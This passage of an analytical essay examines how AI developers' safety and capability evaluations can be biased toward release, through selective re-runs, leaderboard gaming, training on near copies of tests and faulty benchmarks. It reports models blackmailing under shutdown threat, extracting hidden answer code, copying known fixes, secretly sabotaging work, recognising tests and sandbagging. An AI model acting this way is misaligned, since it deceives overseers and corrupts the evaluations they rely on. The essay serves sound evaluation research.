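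The test also needs a fixed numerical threshold that affects the decision. The closest AI example is xAI's 2025 framework, which, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, made release conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. Evaluators separately ask the model what it believes, then count how often its answers under pressure contradict a belief it states consistently.

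xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 0.43, which xAI measured after adding an instruction to be honest. Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the one that doesn't. All three figures were below the limit of 0.50, one of them only barely. If the questions were a random sample, a model with a true rate of exactly 0.50 would score 0.49 or lower about a quarter of the time.

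A score of 0.49 could come from shading or from honest testing of a model close to the limit, and three scores aren't enough to tell which. xAI's publication of a worse figure than before is also only weak evidence of honesty, since any rate below 0.50 would have passed.

Changes to the test make later comparisons harder. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified" in its contents, which suggests that the test was revised. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records that xAI corrected its MASK results, among others, five days after publishing the card. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that it had mistakenly run only the English prompts in its earlier refusal tests. Grok 4 had answered 0% of the harmful requests, while the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% when xAI used all the languages. The mistake may have made Grok 4 look better by comparison, although xAI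 warns that the results aren't directly comparable.

Even a precise limit may be set on the wrong measure. According to the critique of xAI's framework, MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The Grok 4.1 card also reports ten tests of abilities that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, the dangers that most developers' thresholds do concern, but it gives no pass marks for them. On a test of finding mistakes in biology protocols, the score fell from 0.47 for Grok 4 to 0.37, just under the human baseline of 0.38. On a test of troubleshooting experiments, it rose from 0.76 to 0.79 and matched the human baseline. With that many tests, some scores will fall close to some reference value by chance.

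Anthropic set numerical limits for its automated research tests, but it relied mainly on the staff survey once Opus 4.6 had exceeded them. A bunching test would have found nothing wrong with the scores, because the decision depended on a judgement made after the scoring.

Finally, somebody independent would have to repeat the measurement. In one way this is easier for AI, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. An outside team could run the same test on the same copy with the same computing budget, and any consistent difference would point to how the developer had run or reported the test. If the team used a larger budget, the difference would also include any effect of weak elicitation by the developer. But whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist is a judgement rather than a measurement, so an outside team could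 only offer a second judgement.

The Gujarat results are therefore better evidence about incentives than about how biased AI evaluations are. They show that people can report very inaccurate numbers when their client wants a particular answer and nobody checks, and that the same people report more truthfully under different rules. The gap between 7% and 59% came from a market for cheap audits, which the regulator, the plants and the auditors all considered unreliable. Large AI developers may have more in common with the large drug companies, which have reputations to protect and whose results showed little sign of manipulation. But an AI developer also chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and interprets the threshold. This gives it more ways to reach a favourable verdict than an auditor with one reading and one legal limit, and most of those choices would leave no cluster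 in the scores.

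## What does re-running an evaluation do to the estimate?

Running a test several times gives a more accurate estimate if every run counts. If a developer repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes, the estimate becomes biased, even when staff carry out and report each run honestly. Selective repetition leaves a cluster of scores near the threshold, unlike many of the other ways to reach a favourable verdict.

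### Choosing which runs count

The model in the earlier example has a true danger score of 52, the threshold is 50, and scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The table gives the chance that the developer wrongly clears this model under different retesting rules.

| Rule | Chance of wrongly clearing the model |
|---|---:|
| One run | 31% |
| Two runs, averaged | 24% |
| Five runs, averaged | 13% |
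| A second run only if the first is 50 or more, averaged with the first | 38% |
| A second run only if the first is 50 or more, replacing the first | 52% |
| Up to five runs, stopping at the first below 50 | 84% |

Extra runs reduce the error when they happen regardless of the first result, but increase it when they depend on that result. If a second run replaces a failed first one, the model's chance of passing rises from 31% to 52% (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.31). With up to five tries, the model fails only if all five runs are over the threshold, which has a 16% chance (0.69⁵).

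If a developer re-runs an evaluation only after an unwelcome result, averaging the two results reduces the bias, but the developer still clears the model more often than if it had run the test once. This is because it doesn't re-run the test when the first score is good by luck.

The replacement rule creates a bias out of pure noise. On average it moves the reported score by

b = −σφ((T − θ)/σ),

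where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the model at 52, that is −4 × 0.35, or about −1.4 points. For a model at 60, it is less than a tenth of a point, because the second run will almost certainly be unwelcome too. The bias is therefore largest at the threshold and fades on both sides of it.

Re-running unwelcome results would also show up in a bunching test. Suppose a developer tests many models with true scores spread evenly around a threshold of 50, and 100 first results land in a narrow band just below it and 100 in an equally narrow band just above. The developer keeps the results below the threshold and replaces every result above it with a new run. The new runs add about 50 scores to each band, leaving 150 just below the threshold and 50 just above. About 30 scores close to the threshold would usually be enough to detect a split that lopsided, half as many as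 for the milder shading considered earlier.

A reader looking at one reported score has no such clue. The second run is a genuine result with the usual amount of noise, so an error bar calculated from it alone looks normal. The reader needs to know how many runs there were and why the developer stopped. (Anthropic's follow-up with only the five survey respondents who had given worrying answers was a selective re-run of the same kind, with people in place of test runs.)

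### New York's re-marked exams

For years, New York State required its high schools to do selective re-runs. To graduate, students had to pass Regents examinations in five core subjects, generally with at least 65 points out of 100, or 55 for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. If a maths or science paper scored from 60 to 64, the school had to mark it a second time, with different teachers rating the open-ended answers. No such rule applied to a 65. (The permitting side here is above the threshold, since a high score lets the student pass.)

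Even honest marking would have produced some bias under that rule, because a paper that deserved 66 but got 63 could still pass on re-marking, while errors that turned a fail into a pass were left in place.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, concluded that teachers deliberately raised students' scores so that they would pass. They studied about 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010, counting only each student's first attempt in a subject. They compared the scores near the pass marks of 55 and 65 with a smooth curve fitted to the rest. There were fewer scores than the curve predicted just below each pass mark, and more at or just above it. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts for converting raw points into final scores.

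Dee and colleagues used this method to estimate that teachers had inflated 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark, or about 6% of all exams. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass marks, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

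The 2011 change is good evidence about re-marking, since local teachers still did the marking. But the rule itself probably wasn't the only thing that mattered. Teachers also inflated scores in English and social studies, where the rule didn't apply, somewhat more than in maths and science. Dee and colleagues suggest that the practice of re-marking near misses may have influenced marking in other subjects. Teachers may also have taken the order to stop as a sign that the state was watching.

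School ratings and performance pay could not explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Staff at an AI company could favour a release for similarly decent reasons, such as loyalty to colleagues who had worked on the model for months, so removing the financial incentive might not remove the bias.

### Reporting the highest score

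Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot of a model reached on its automated weapons tests, which is roughly the opposite of replacing unwelcome results. If it tested five snapshots that all had a true score of 52, the highest result would average 56.7, and Anthropic would wrongly clear the model only 0.3% of the time.

Using the highest score from several snapshots produces more false alarms. If the true score were 46, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of five snapshots would reach 50, compared with 16% for a single run. That may be acceptable when testing for a dangerous ability, since a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. There are also real differences between the snapshots. If an earlier snapshot did better than the finished model, later training may have hidden the ability instead of removing it.

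Taking the highest score, like averaging, doesn't correct a bias that all the runs share. The highest score also depends on how many snapshots the developer tests. With the same 4 points of noise, the highest of two results averages 2.3 points above the true score, and the highest of ten averages 6.2 points above it. A developer that tested ten snapshots of one model and two of the next could report a drop of about four points even if the two models were equally dangerous. Readers therefore need to know how many snapshots were tested as well as the score.

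Picking the highest result for a safety score errs toward release, so the cautious choice is the lowest. Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and the model's true rate is 94%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. A single run would reach 95% about 16% of the time, but the highest of five runs would reach it about 58% of the time.

Anthropic states that the results in its Mythos Preview system card come from the final snapshot unless it says otherwise, so its safety scores normally describe the finished model rather than its best-behaved version. Selection can still affect a final snapshot's score. If a developer keeps training until a model passes a safety test, or picks the snapshot to release by its score on that test, the passing or highest score will partly reflect good luck. Testing the chosen snapshot again on new questions would give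 an unbiased estimate.

### When is it right to test again?

Developers sometimes have to re-run an evaluation because leaving a known error in place would be worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a bug in software that marked multiple-choice answers. The software searched each response for a capital letter, so when a model began a sentence with "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as "I". The bug made one framework for building AI agents appear to score 48 percentage points higher than another on questions about AI. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

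A second bug left out the answer options, so models could not pick "unknown" on a test of social bias. As a result, the agent frameworks appeared to make the models far more biased. Both false results had plausible explanations, and Gringras discovered the errors only by reading the raw prompts and responses. Checking only surprising results can therefore miss errors, because a false result may be what people expected.

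A better test is another good reason to re-run an evaluation. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks in its main test of AI agents from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, so the interval is still wide but much more useful.

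Better elicitation can also justify a re-run, and for dangerous capabilities it usually raises the score, which is against the developer's interest. A changed model needs a new test too, because the old score is for a different system. But a developer could use small changes as an excuse to test again. If the developer lightly retrained the model in the example four times without changing its true score of 52, and tested every version, it would have an 84% chance of at least one result below 50.

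In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it calculates time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a model attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a person would need for the task, h is the length of task the model completes half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The original calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the end of the range, where there are few tasks to pin it down. A shallower curve gets there later and gives a longer time horizon.

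Removing the penalty reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a release threshold had depended on time horizons, the correction would have moved those models toward the side that permits release. The correction doesn't appear to have been selective, because METR ran no new tests, applied the same change to every model and published the old and new results side by side. The change also tended to raise the estimates for weak models, and METR isn't the company releasing the models.

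Time horizon estimates can behave oddly near the limits of the test. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, which raised the estimate. A developer that re-ran only those failures, perhaps because they looked like glitches, would have improved the model's record and lowered the estimate of its ability.

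### Changing the test between runs

A developer can also get a new result by changing the question format, the software around the model, the scoring or the analysis. If the developer chooses between these versions after seeing the scores, each version has the same effect as an extra run.

Two analyses that METR considers reasonable gave very different time horizons for Opus 4.6. The standard analysis gave 11 hours and 59 minutes, while leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available reduced this to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Excluding public tasks guards against a model having seen them in training, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised a group of public research tasks on which it did especially well. With a hypothetical threshold of ten hours, the choice of analysis would determine whether the model exceeded it.

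Most of the other reasonable changes that METR tried also lowered recent estimates. For example, correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size. The results mostly stayed inside the published confidence interval, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. METR reported the full range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the analysis. A developer could instead publish only the lowest figure without saying anything false.

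Gringras measured the effect of test conditions on safety scores. In an experiment separate from the main study, five models answered 220 questions in two formats, once with a list of options and once in their own words. The table shows the average scores, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| What the test measures | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
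| Resisting the urge to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

If a developer required a score of 95% for avoiding stereotypes, the average model would fail with multiple-choice questions and pass comfortably with open-ended ones. The open-ended format made the models look safer on all three safety tests and less knowledgeable on the fourth. A developer that switched to it would be moving both kinds of score toward the permitting side, assuming that tests of dangerous knowledge respond as the general knowledge test did, which Gringras didn't examine. (A fifth test, of facts about AI, showed no clear difference, but it had only ten questions.)

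Part of each gap may come from the marking, because software compared the multiple-choice answers with a key while an AI judge assessed the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore measure the combined effect of changing the format and the marking. This hardly matters for a threshold decision, because a developer would normally change both together. The gaps also don't show which format gives an estimate closer to the truth.

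The main study compared six models on four safety tests, with and without scaffolding, and produced 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by less than a point. The third split each question into parts, answered them in separate model calls, and combined the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, apparently in part because those calls usually didn't include the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on a subset of questions, four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost.

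The effects also varied by model. On the test of agreeing with the user, the scaffold that split questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Two developers who each picked the scaffold that made their own model look best could therefore pick different ones and each defend the choice, so the rule for choosing a scaffold has to be set before anyone sees the results.

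Gringras then estimated how well a combined safety score would hold up if someone swapped in other tests and scaffolds. In outline, the measure is

G = differences between models ÷ (differences between models + shifts caused by the choice of tests and scaffolds),

with both quantities measured as variances. A value of 1 would mean that the score separates the models perfectly whatever tests and scaffolds someone picks, and 0 would mean that it carries no lasting information about them. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

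These data don't show that a combined safety score is reliable, which a developer would first have to show before basing a release decision on one. They don't prove that safety scores are unreliable either, because the interval covers nearly everything from useless to very good, largely because the calculation used only five models. The estimate also changed a lot with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the test of agreeing with the user, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records.

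The study has other limits. It tested bias, truthfulness, agreement with users and refusals, but not weapons or hacking ability. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving that model out reduced the effect of the most harmful scaffold from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Counting every run

A developer can avoid the bias from selective re-runs by choosing the number of runs in advance and reporting the average of all of them with an error bar. The standard error of that average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and n is the number of runs. With five runs in the example, it is 4/√5, or about 1.8 points.

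A cautious developer could then clear a model only if its average score is far enough below the threshold that noise is unlikely to explain the gap. To keep the risk of clearing a model whose true score is exactly 50 at 5%, the developer would require the average of five runs to be below 50 − 1.645 × 1.8, or about 47.1. This rule would wrongly clear a model with a true score of 52 only 0.3% of the time, the same as reporting the highest of five scores. But it would correctly clear a model with a true score of 46 in 72% of cases, compared with 42% for the highest-score rule. If the differences between runs are pure noise, averaging is as safe and raises fewer false alarms. The highest score has an advantage only if the snapshots really differ or if elicitation works better in some runs than in others.

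Repeating a test also can't make up for having too few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the developer could have asked. If a model answers n questions K times each, the standard error is

SE = √((V + W/K)/n).

V is how much the model's success rate varies from question to question, and W is how much its answers to the same question vary between attempts. More attempts per question reduce only the error that comes from W. With 100 questions, V = 0.15 and W = 0.10, one attempt per question gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Ten attempts reduce it to 4.0, and a hundred attempts only to 3.9. Doubling the number of questions, with one attempt each, would reduce it to 3.5.

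Similar questions also need an adjustment, because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of related tasks. To calculate its confidence intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. METR believes task selection is the biggest source of uncertainty in its results, so running the same tasks again would do little to narrow the intervals.

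Evaluators should report all reasonable analyses, as they should with runs. Gringras tried 18 combinations of tests, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and the scaffold that split up questions lowered the safety score in every one. This supports the finding much more strongly than any single combination could.

Some runs will still fail for technical reasons, and some developers will discard runs in which the model cheated. Developers can define a failed run beforehand, apply that definition to high and low scores alike, and publish the discarded results next to the others. If a model scored 53, 51, 49, 54 and 52, and the developer dropped the 54 because a tool crashed, readers could then see that the average was 51.8 with that run and 51.25 without it, both above the threshold of 50.

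## How does benchmark gaming change the bias?

Benchmark gaming can bias a decision for or against release. Training a model on the answers to a hacking test makes it look more dangerous than it is, while training it on a test of refusals makes it look safer than it is. Models can also distort a score without the developer's involvement, by finding the answers during the test or by behaving differently once they recognise that it is a test.

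### A leaderboard with private practice runs

The best-documented gaming by developers concerns advertised ability, not danger. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j).

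The scores are fair only if developers don't choose which results count. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the one they preferred. They analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, the one model Meta then published there ranked second.

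To measure how much luck affects such a choice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Given the published margins of error, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that much noise, the highest score would be about 22 points above the true score on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, so a developer can gain more by choosing between versions that differ.

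Singh and colleagues also trained a small model with different shares of Arena conversations in its training data. Its win rate against a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena conversations to 49.9% when they made up 70% of the data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training improved its answers to Arena's kind of prompt without a measurable gain in general knowledge.

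The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said that any provider could test several versions, that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. They were right to question the paper's simulated gains, which depend on how much the researchers assumed versions vary. The paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to users too rarely.

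New votes remove luck from a score, but not an advantage gained by training on similar prompts, because new voters ask similar things. Of the prompts users entered in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately. But Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available only on Arena must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

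None of the release thresholds described so far depends on an Arena score. But the same habits could inflate a dangerous-capability score if a developer trained on material close to a hacking test to improve its coding results. At first, that error favours caution by making the model look more dangerous than it is. But it also means staff have a good reason to discount any high score on the test, and nobody knows how large the discount should be. OpenAI avoided that problem with Astra by retesting it on newer software flaws.

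### Training toward a safety test

Training a model toward a safety test shifts its score toward permitting release. The shift can be large. In fictional scenarios where an AI model was threatened with shutdown, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96% of the time, but Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of training produces such an improvement. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in invented dilemmas that resembled the test. The rate of misconduct on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that material. But this kind of training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated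 audits. The paper calls it risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training on near copies of a test changes the bias b but barely changes the true level θ. A developer that required a misconduct rate below 5% on the test would have rejected the original model, which had a rate of 22%, and accepted the retrained one, which had a rate of 1%, although the two behaved about equally badly outside the test.

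Training material that was less similar to the test worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. Training on these examples matched the improvement on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and produced the best result on a broader assessment of behaviour. A better safety score can therefore reflect a real change, and knowing how closely the training resembled the test helps in judging whether it does.

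Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the near copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Comparing the two on blackmail alone would have shown almost no difference. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the developer and is unfavorable to its own product.

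OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, before the final stages of training, on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that similar documents helped and that the benefit lasted through later training. The two teams used different models, documents and tests, so both results could be right.

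Tests with new wording mostly support the pessimistic view. In *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), rewording prompts without changing their meaning made safety failures much more common, while usefulness scores changed by at most four points. *aiXamine* (2026) calls the underlying problem "behavioral overfitting", meaning that models learn to refuse familiar kinds of harmful request but not new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety filters performed much worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, although the new prompts may simply have been harder.

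*BabelSafe* (2026) is one counterexample. It trained a safety filter only on its own benchmark and reports that the filter did well on six others. It attributes this to the written rules on which it based the training. However, a filter only has to label text as safe or unsafe, which is a narrower job than behaving well in an unfamiliar situation.

### Models that exploit the scorer

A model that cheats on a capability test usually gets a score that overstates its capability. Once evaluators notice the cheating, how they choose to treat the affected runs can change the result more than anything else.

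METR (2026) found benchmark gaming when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

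| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would have been below it with cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two treatments. Counting cheating as failure is therefore the most favourable to release, but it is METR's standard method, so METR didn't pick it after seeing the results.

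Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator had blocked the cheating, the model could have solved anywhere from none to all of the four, so its honest success rate lies between 30% and 70%. Discarding the tasks gives a good estimate only if they were about as hard as the others. METR found that discarding left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

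An experiment by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, suggests that counting cheating as failure can greatly understate a model's ability. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the coding test SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the known fix, mostly on the public web. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting every copied fix as a failure would have given a score of about 32%, so Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the problems whose answers it had copied. If the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, the 11.3-hour figure is too low.

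Cursor recommends tests built from private code, including its own, so it has an interest in showing that public ones leak. But its own model lost even more without the leaks, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so inflation can vary greatly between versions of a model. NIST, the US standards agency, cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more. Jain found smaller gaps and no such increase among OpenAI's models.

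Evaluators can often detect blatant cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and found that an AI judge was highly effective at identifying clear cases. Deciding what counts as cheating is harder. NIST argues that a solution undermines a test if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. By that standard, looking up a fix is cheating on a test of programming but not on a test of how well a model uses the resources a real programmer would have. On a hacking test, breaking into the scorer may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability the test is meant to measure.

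METR had no usable time horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the lower threshold, High. Both conclusions may be right, but METR's rests on judgement and on data from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR said it understood the review as a check for confidential information and that it had changed no conclusions as a result.

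### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which would make its safety score too high. Researchers usually measure this recognition by counting the runs in which a model writes that the situation may be an evaluation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for a simulated AI laboratory, with 20 runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in 60% of its runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25%, while the other models did so in 10% or fewer. These figures leave out any recognition that a model didn't write down.

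Recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the laboratory's work in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on this model, so the rates don't describe its normal behaviour.

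Improvements over time are hard to interpret if models can recognise tests. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer et al., 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to elicit deception, cheating and similar behaviour. Such behaviour was detected in 14% of cases for the best model and 73% for the worst. Newer generations did much better than older ones, but the paper suggests that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. If so, part of the apparent gain in safety is bias, but the scores don't show how much.

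METR faced the same ambiguity with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse too. METR also said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a drop in detected misconduct means that models are behaving better or hiding their misconduct.

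Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, lowers a model's capability score, so on a dangerous-capability test it favours release. Evaluators have few ways to measure it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that few test whether models represent their own abilities accurately. Tests for strategic deception, which includes sandbagging, are still at an early stage. As mentioned earlier, Astra could underperform undetected when told to, but that doesn't show that it has ever done so without being told.

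### Faulty tests

Some scores are wrong because the test is badly made. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, a model writes fixes for bugs reported in public software projects, and hidden tests check the fixes. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 problems. OpenAI said faulty evaluations could lead it to underestimate or overestimate its models in important risk categories.

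By February 2026 OpenAI had given up on the cleaned-up set as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected correct fixes and made models look less capable than they are.

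The audit also found an error in the other direction. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of some problems or their official fixes, so the models must have seen this material in training. A model that remembers the function name a test requires can pass that test, while a better programmer who hasn't seen the name would fail it.

These two errors make a high score ambiguous. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. That score could have come from a model that programs very well and had not memorized any answers, or from a weaker model that had memorized some of them.

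Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, it was unlikely to find tests so lenient that a wrong fix could pass. It later screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and found both kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and noted that results like these inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

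The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On that count, about 30 of the broken tasks had lenient tests. To pass the others, a model may have guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or copied the official fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

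### Why opposite errors may not cancel

The table shows the usual direction of each error. "Toward release" means that the error moves the score to the permitting side.

| Source of error | Dangerous-capability score | Safety score | Could a decision body tell the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains on test material or near copies | Too high, away from release | Too high, toward release | Usually, if it also sees results from a new test of similar difficulty |
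| Developer reports the highest-scoring of many versions | Too high, away from release | Too high, toward release | Yes, if it knows how many versions the developer tried |
| Model exploits the scorer | Too high if cheating counts as success, often too low if it counts as failure | Usually too high, toward release | Often, for cheating that evaluators detect |
| Model recognises the test | Too low if the model holds back, toward release | Probably too high, toward release | Rarely, because a model may not write down that it has recognised the test |
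| Model deliberately underperforms | Too low, toward release | Depends on the test | Rarely, because it resembles a lack of ability |
| Test rejects correct or safe answers | Too low, toward release | Too low, away from release | Yes, after an audit of failed answers |
| Test accepts wrong or unsafe answers | Too high, away from release | Too high, toward release | Yes, after an audit of passed answers |

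Inflated scores might occasionally offset weak elicitation, but then correcting only the inflation can make the verdict wrong. Suppose a model's true danger score is 52 and the threshold is 50. Weak elicitation lowers the score by six points and leaked answers raise it by six, so the model scores 52 and the developer correctly judges it to be over the threshold. If the developer then finds and closes the leak, the score falls to 46 and the developer wrongly clears the model, despite having acted honestly throughout.

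The errors also change at different rates. Leaked answers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by 14 points, while the benchmark's faulty tests stayed the same. Two errors that cancel for one model would therefore probably not cancel for the next. Even if the errors averaged zero across many models, they would mislead people about individual ones. If one error varies by 3 points and an unrelated one by 4, their sum varies by 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²).

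An error in one kind of score can't make up for an error in another. Suppose leaked answers inflate a model's hacking score, and the developer responds by adding safeguards. If the developer has also trained the model on near copies of the safeguard test, the safeguards will look stronger than they are, and the developer will accept protection that doesn't work. An inflated hacking score also doesn't correct a biology score that is too low, because each danger has its own threshold.

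The one-sided checking described earlier could upset any balance. A developer has more reason to look for leaked answers in a dangerous-capability test than to check whether a safety score depends on familiar questions, because removing leaked answers lowers the dangerous-capability score.

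## Can the people who decide correct for a biased estimate?

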